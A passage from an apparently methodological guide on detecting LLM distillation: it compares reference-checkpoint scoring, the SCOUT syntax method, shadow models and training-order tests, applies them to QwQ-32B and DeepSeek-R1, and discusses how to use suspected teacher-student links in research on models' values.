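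If the figures are right, the scale is large enough to matter, since sixteen million exchanges is about seven times the size of Olmo 3's Instruct SFT set. But the count doesn't show how many exchanges entered a model's training data, which model they went into, or whether any concerned moral questions, and outsiders can't check the logs.

### Scoring candidate teachers against an earlier checkpoint

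Without the logs, researchers have to look for traces of a teacher in the student model itself. An obvious approach is to check which candidate teacher's text the student finds most probable, but some models write text that every other model finds easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far the student has moved from an earlier checkpoint of its own lineage:

1. Choose a reference checkpoint from before the suspected distillation, such as the student's base model.
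2. Collect each candidate teacher's answers to a set of public prompts. They need not be the prompts used in the real distillation.
3. Measure the loss of the student and of the reference checkpoint on every answer. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower loss means that the model finds the text more likely.
4. Subtract the student's loss from the reference's, average over the prompts, and rank the candidates.

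The score of candidate teacher $k$ is

$$f_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ell_R(x_i,y_i^{k}) - \ell_S(x_i,y_i^{k})\big]$$

Here $y_i^k$ is the teacher's answer to prompt $x_i$, and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the losses of the reference and the student. The table shows invented losses for three candidates:

| Candidate teacher | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
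| B | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The student gives A's text the highest probability, but so did the reference, before any distillation. B's text gained the most. Its score of 0.35 means that the student gives each token of B's answers about 1.4 times the probability that the reference gave it ($e^{0.35} \approx 1.42$). Any training on worked solutions might produce the smaller gains for A and C. B is therefore the most likely teacher, with a score 0.23 higher than C's.

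Rawat and colleagues tested the method on students they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned four small base models on answers from three teachers (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-120B) to two sets of mathematics prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. Ranking by the student's probabilities alone, without a reference, succeeded for only two. In a separate run, the method ranked the right teacher first after a student had trained on just 32 examples.

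The method also worked on seven released models whose developers had disclosed the teacher but not the training details. DeepSeek distilled six of them from R1, and another group made the seventh, s1.1-32B. The method ranked R1 first among ten candidate teachers for all seven.

**The method can misidentify the teacher when the reference is poorly chosen or the teacher was given unusual instructions.** It never identified GPT-OSS as the teacher when the student had started from the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B but the reference was the base version. The difference between student and reference then included Meta's post-training as well as the distillation, and the post-training may have hidden the teacher's effect. When Llama was the teacher and had been told to answer in a special format, which the researchers pretended not to know, the method identified it for only two of four students.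 This rose to three when the researchers first showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers.

**Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem.** Models such as R1 write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. When Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, the method failed on all seven released models. Many closed models show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so a low score for one of them does not rule out distillation.

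A teacher that writes no separate reasoning can still be identified, as Llama 3.3 was for all seven of its students. Identifying the teacher seems to be harder when the student learned from reasoning that the researcher can't see.

### Why detection is harder than identification

Ranking always puts one candidate first, even if none of them taught the student. To decide whether any distillation took place, Rawat and colleagues used how far the top candidate led the runner-up. They tested each student once with its true teacher among the candidates and once without, and looked for a threshold that separated the two cases.

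A threshold of 0.067 gave the right verdict in 85.5% of tests on the researchers' own student models, but in only 53.6% of tests on the seven released models. The second result is barely better than guessing, since the true teacher was present in half of the tests.

The size of the lead depends heavily on the teacher. When the researchers set the threshold using six of the released models and tested the seventh, accuracy rose to 92.9%, but all seven had the same teacher. Among the students they had trained themselves, accuracy was 82.9% when the threshold came from students of other base models, and 60.5% when it came from students of other teachers. A researcher investigating an undisclosed teacher usually has to set the threshold using students of other teachers.

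The final, stricter test requires the same teacher to rank first on both sets of prompts, with a lead significantly above the threshold on each. With the threshold set on other base models, this test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of Llama's seven students. It also missed s1.1-32B, whose lead on one set was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176.

This weakness matters for research on values because a model may give advice about marriage or work without writing long reasoning, and a test could easily miss that another model was distilled from it. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

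### The cases of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. They used its November 2024 preview as the reference. DeepSeek-R1, released between the two, ranked first among the candidate teachers by a clear margin on both sets of prompts. The order of release fits the idea that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs.

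For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference was a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so the comparison covers far more than one stage of training.

A second test relies on o1's unusual habit of often using special characters outside the basic English set. The researchers scored o1's original text and a copy with each special character replaced by a code. A model trained on o1's outputs should have learned to expect the original. The gap between the two scores was 0.057 to 0.073 in four such models, at most 0.037 in models with no expected link to o1, and 0.937 in R1.

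R1's gap is more than ten times that of the known students. This is a reason for suspicion but also for caution, because part of the gap could come from using a distant reference model. GPT-OSS-120B's gap was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference but 0.32 with the smaller GPT-OSS model. Later training on text with more special characters might also widen the gap.

Rawat and colleagues call these results a preliminary exploration that can't support definitive conclusions. They validated the method on one teacher and one final round of SFT, while real models may have several teachers at several stages. The candidate teachers may also have been distilled from one another, so the top-ranked one could be a model related to the true teacher. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying, so replication by a group with no stake in the dispute would be valuable.

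### Methods that need different access

The reference-based method depends on an earlier checkpoint, which an outsider may not have. Jang and colleagues developed an alternative called SCOUT that uses only text. It replaces every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. The counts give each candidate teacher a profile of typical sentence structures. SCOUT then measures how far the student's answers are from each profile:

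$$Z_k = \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\delta_{i,k}-\mu_{i,k}\big)$$

Here $\delta_{i,k}$ is the distance between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the profile of candidate $k$, $\mu_{i,k}$ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest $Z_k$ is the likely teacher. Subtracting $\mu_{i,k}$ corrects for candidates whose style is close to that of all the others.

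Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two of the R1 distillations. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, with both mathematics and conversation prompts. With mathematics prompts, the reference-based method also identified R1 for all twelve when the reference was the model from before distillation, but for only three when it was the already distilled parent. With conversation prompts, it identified R1 for none or four of the models, depending on the prompt set, even when the reference was the model from before distillation. The reference-based method did better when the students had been distilled on conversations, detecting 13 of 19, while SCOUT detected 15.

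SCOUT's accuracy drops sharply when the candidates include models closely related to the teacher, and later SFT can erase the evidence of distillation. SCOUT measures sentence structure, which may survive training that changes a model's values, so a match suggests that the student learned from a teacher's text, but not that it still has the teacher's priorities.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, use *shadow models*, which are models trained to show what distillation would look like. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama 3.2 3B on a Qwen model's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then measured whether a suspect model predicts Qwen's reasoning more like the first group or the second. The result is a p-value:

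$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of independent shadow models that score at least as high as the suspect}}{M+1}$$

where $M$ is the number of independent shadow models. With $M = 50$, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The test detected every distilled suspect and falsely accused none.

The conditions were favourable, though. The shadow models shared the suspect's base model and training procedure, and the test questions came from the same set as its training questions. Only a teacher's owner with logs of the suspect's queries is likely to have such questions. The methods therefore suit different users:

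| Method | From the student | From the teacher | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities | Text, including any reasoning | Token probabilities from an earlier checkpoint |
| Jang and colleagues | Text | Text | A pool of other candidates |
| Chen and Du | Token probabilities or predicted tokens | Written reasoning | Query logs and many fine-tuned shadow models |

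SCOUT is often the only practical choice for an academic study of commercial assistants. When an open model's developer has released earlier checkpoints, the researcher can also run the reference-based method and check whether the results match.

### Using suspected links in a study of values

The researcher can record the results as a graph with an arrow from each likely teacher to its student. Each model version needs its own entry, because influence may run in both directions between two companies over time. The arrows should also carry the type of evidence, as in this example:

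| Teacher | Student | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | s1.1-32B and DeepSeek's six distillations | Documentation |
| DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | Detection score, order of release |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Detection score |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Detection score, special characters, OpenAI's general accusation |

If "Qwen" were a single entry, it would appear as both teacher and student of DeepSeek-R1. The graph also shows indirect links. For example, s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B may both have R1 as a teacher, so their similarity should not count as agreement between independent models.

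The next step is to calculate the average similarity of value profiles three times: for all pairs, without pairs that have a documented link, and without pairs that have any suspected link. If the average hardly changes, the known and suspected links can't account for much of the overall similarity. This comparison would still miss a teacher common to the whole sample, as it would any other cause that all the models share.

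Alternatively, the researcher can keep every pair and include documented links and suspected links as separate terms in the regression for released models. Links the researcher misses will shrink the estimated effect of a link. Suppose linked pairs have a similarity of 0.90 and truly unrelated pairs 0.60. If 30% of the pairs coded as unrelated are linked, that group averages 0.69, and the apparent effect of a link falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

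**Dates allow a stronger test.** If a student learned its values from a teacher, the two should become more alike after the suspected distillation. They might also become more alike because all new models are converging, so the researcher has to subtract the change relative to other models:

$$E = \big[S(a_1,T)-S(a_0,T)\big] - \big[\bar{S}(a_1,U)-\bar{S}(a_0,U)\big]$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the student's versions from before and after the suspected date, $T$ is the suspected teacher, and $U$ is a set of comparable models with no known link to the student. Suppose similarity with R1 rose from 0.50 for the preview of QwQ-32B to 0.70 for the final version, while average similarity with the models in $U$ rose from 0.50 to 0.62. The rise specific to R1 would be 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, which the researcher would compare with the noise floor.

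The teacher's profile must come from the same version in both comparisons, or a change in the teacher could look like a change in the student. Some of the other models should also write out their reasoning, because learning to reason might itself make a student more like R1. It also helps to repeat the calculation for two versions of the student from before the teacher's release. If the rise is equally large, the method is detecting something other than distillation.

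### When similarity is both the evidence and the outcome

The easiest mistake in such a study is to treat similar outputs as proof of distillation and then use distillation to explain the similarity. Suppose two developers train on nearly the same web text and neither copies the other. Their models write alike and have similar values. A detection method based on style links them, so the researcher codes the pair as distilled. The researcher then finds that linked pairs have more similar values than unlinked ones and wrongly attributes the effect of the shared web text to distillation.

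Two models can resemble each other closely even if neither was derived from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

Recent results on commercial models are easy to misuse in this way. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to tell whether a text most resembles the writing of GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It correctly identified the teachers of six distilled models whose teachers were known. In tests on recent releases, it classified 94% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts as most similar to Claude's, along with 85% of Kimi-K2.6's and 85% of GLM 5.2's. It classified 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts as most similar to GPT's.

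Ko and colleagues don't assume that any of these models were distilled. The system can choose only among three families, so a model that learned from a fourth would still get one of the three labels. It can also reject a text that fits none of the families well. It rejected at most 0.4% of the recent models' texts, compared with 68% and 75% for Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B, which have no reported distillation from the three families. But those two models date from 2024, so their age may explain part of the difference.

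Basing the links on mathematics answers and measuring values with separate questions avoids using the same outputs twice, but shared training text could still affect both sets of answers. The reference-based method does better because it measures change from an earlier checkpoint, which removes similarities that already existed at that point. It doesn't remove similarities that arose later from another source, such as a new collection of web pages that both developers used.

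A test of whether one model was built from another needs evidence that similar training text can't produce. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the original model's training data. Models memorize recently seen text better, so a derivative should assign slightly higher probability to later examples than to earlier ones. An unrelated model shouldn't show this pattern, even if it trained on the same documents, because the original model's developer shuffled them at random. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases.

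That test detects models descended from another model's weights and requires that other model's training data in the order it was used, so it can't show whether QwQ-32B learned from R1's answers. Comparable evidence of a link between teacher and student comes from documentation of the training data, query logs, or an experiment in which the researcher chose the teacher.
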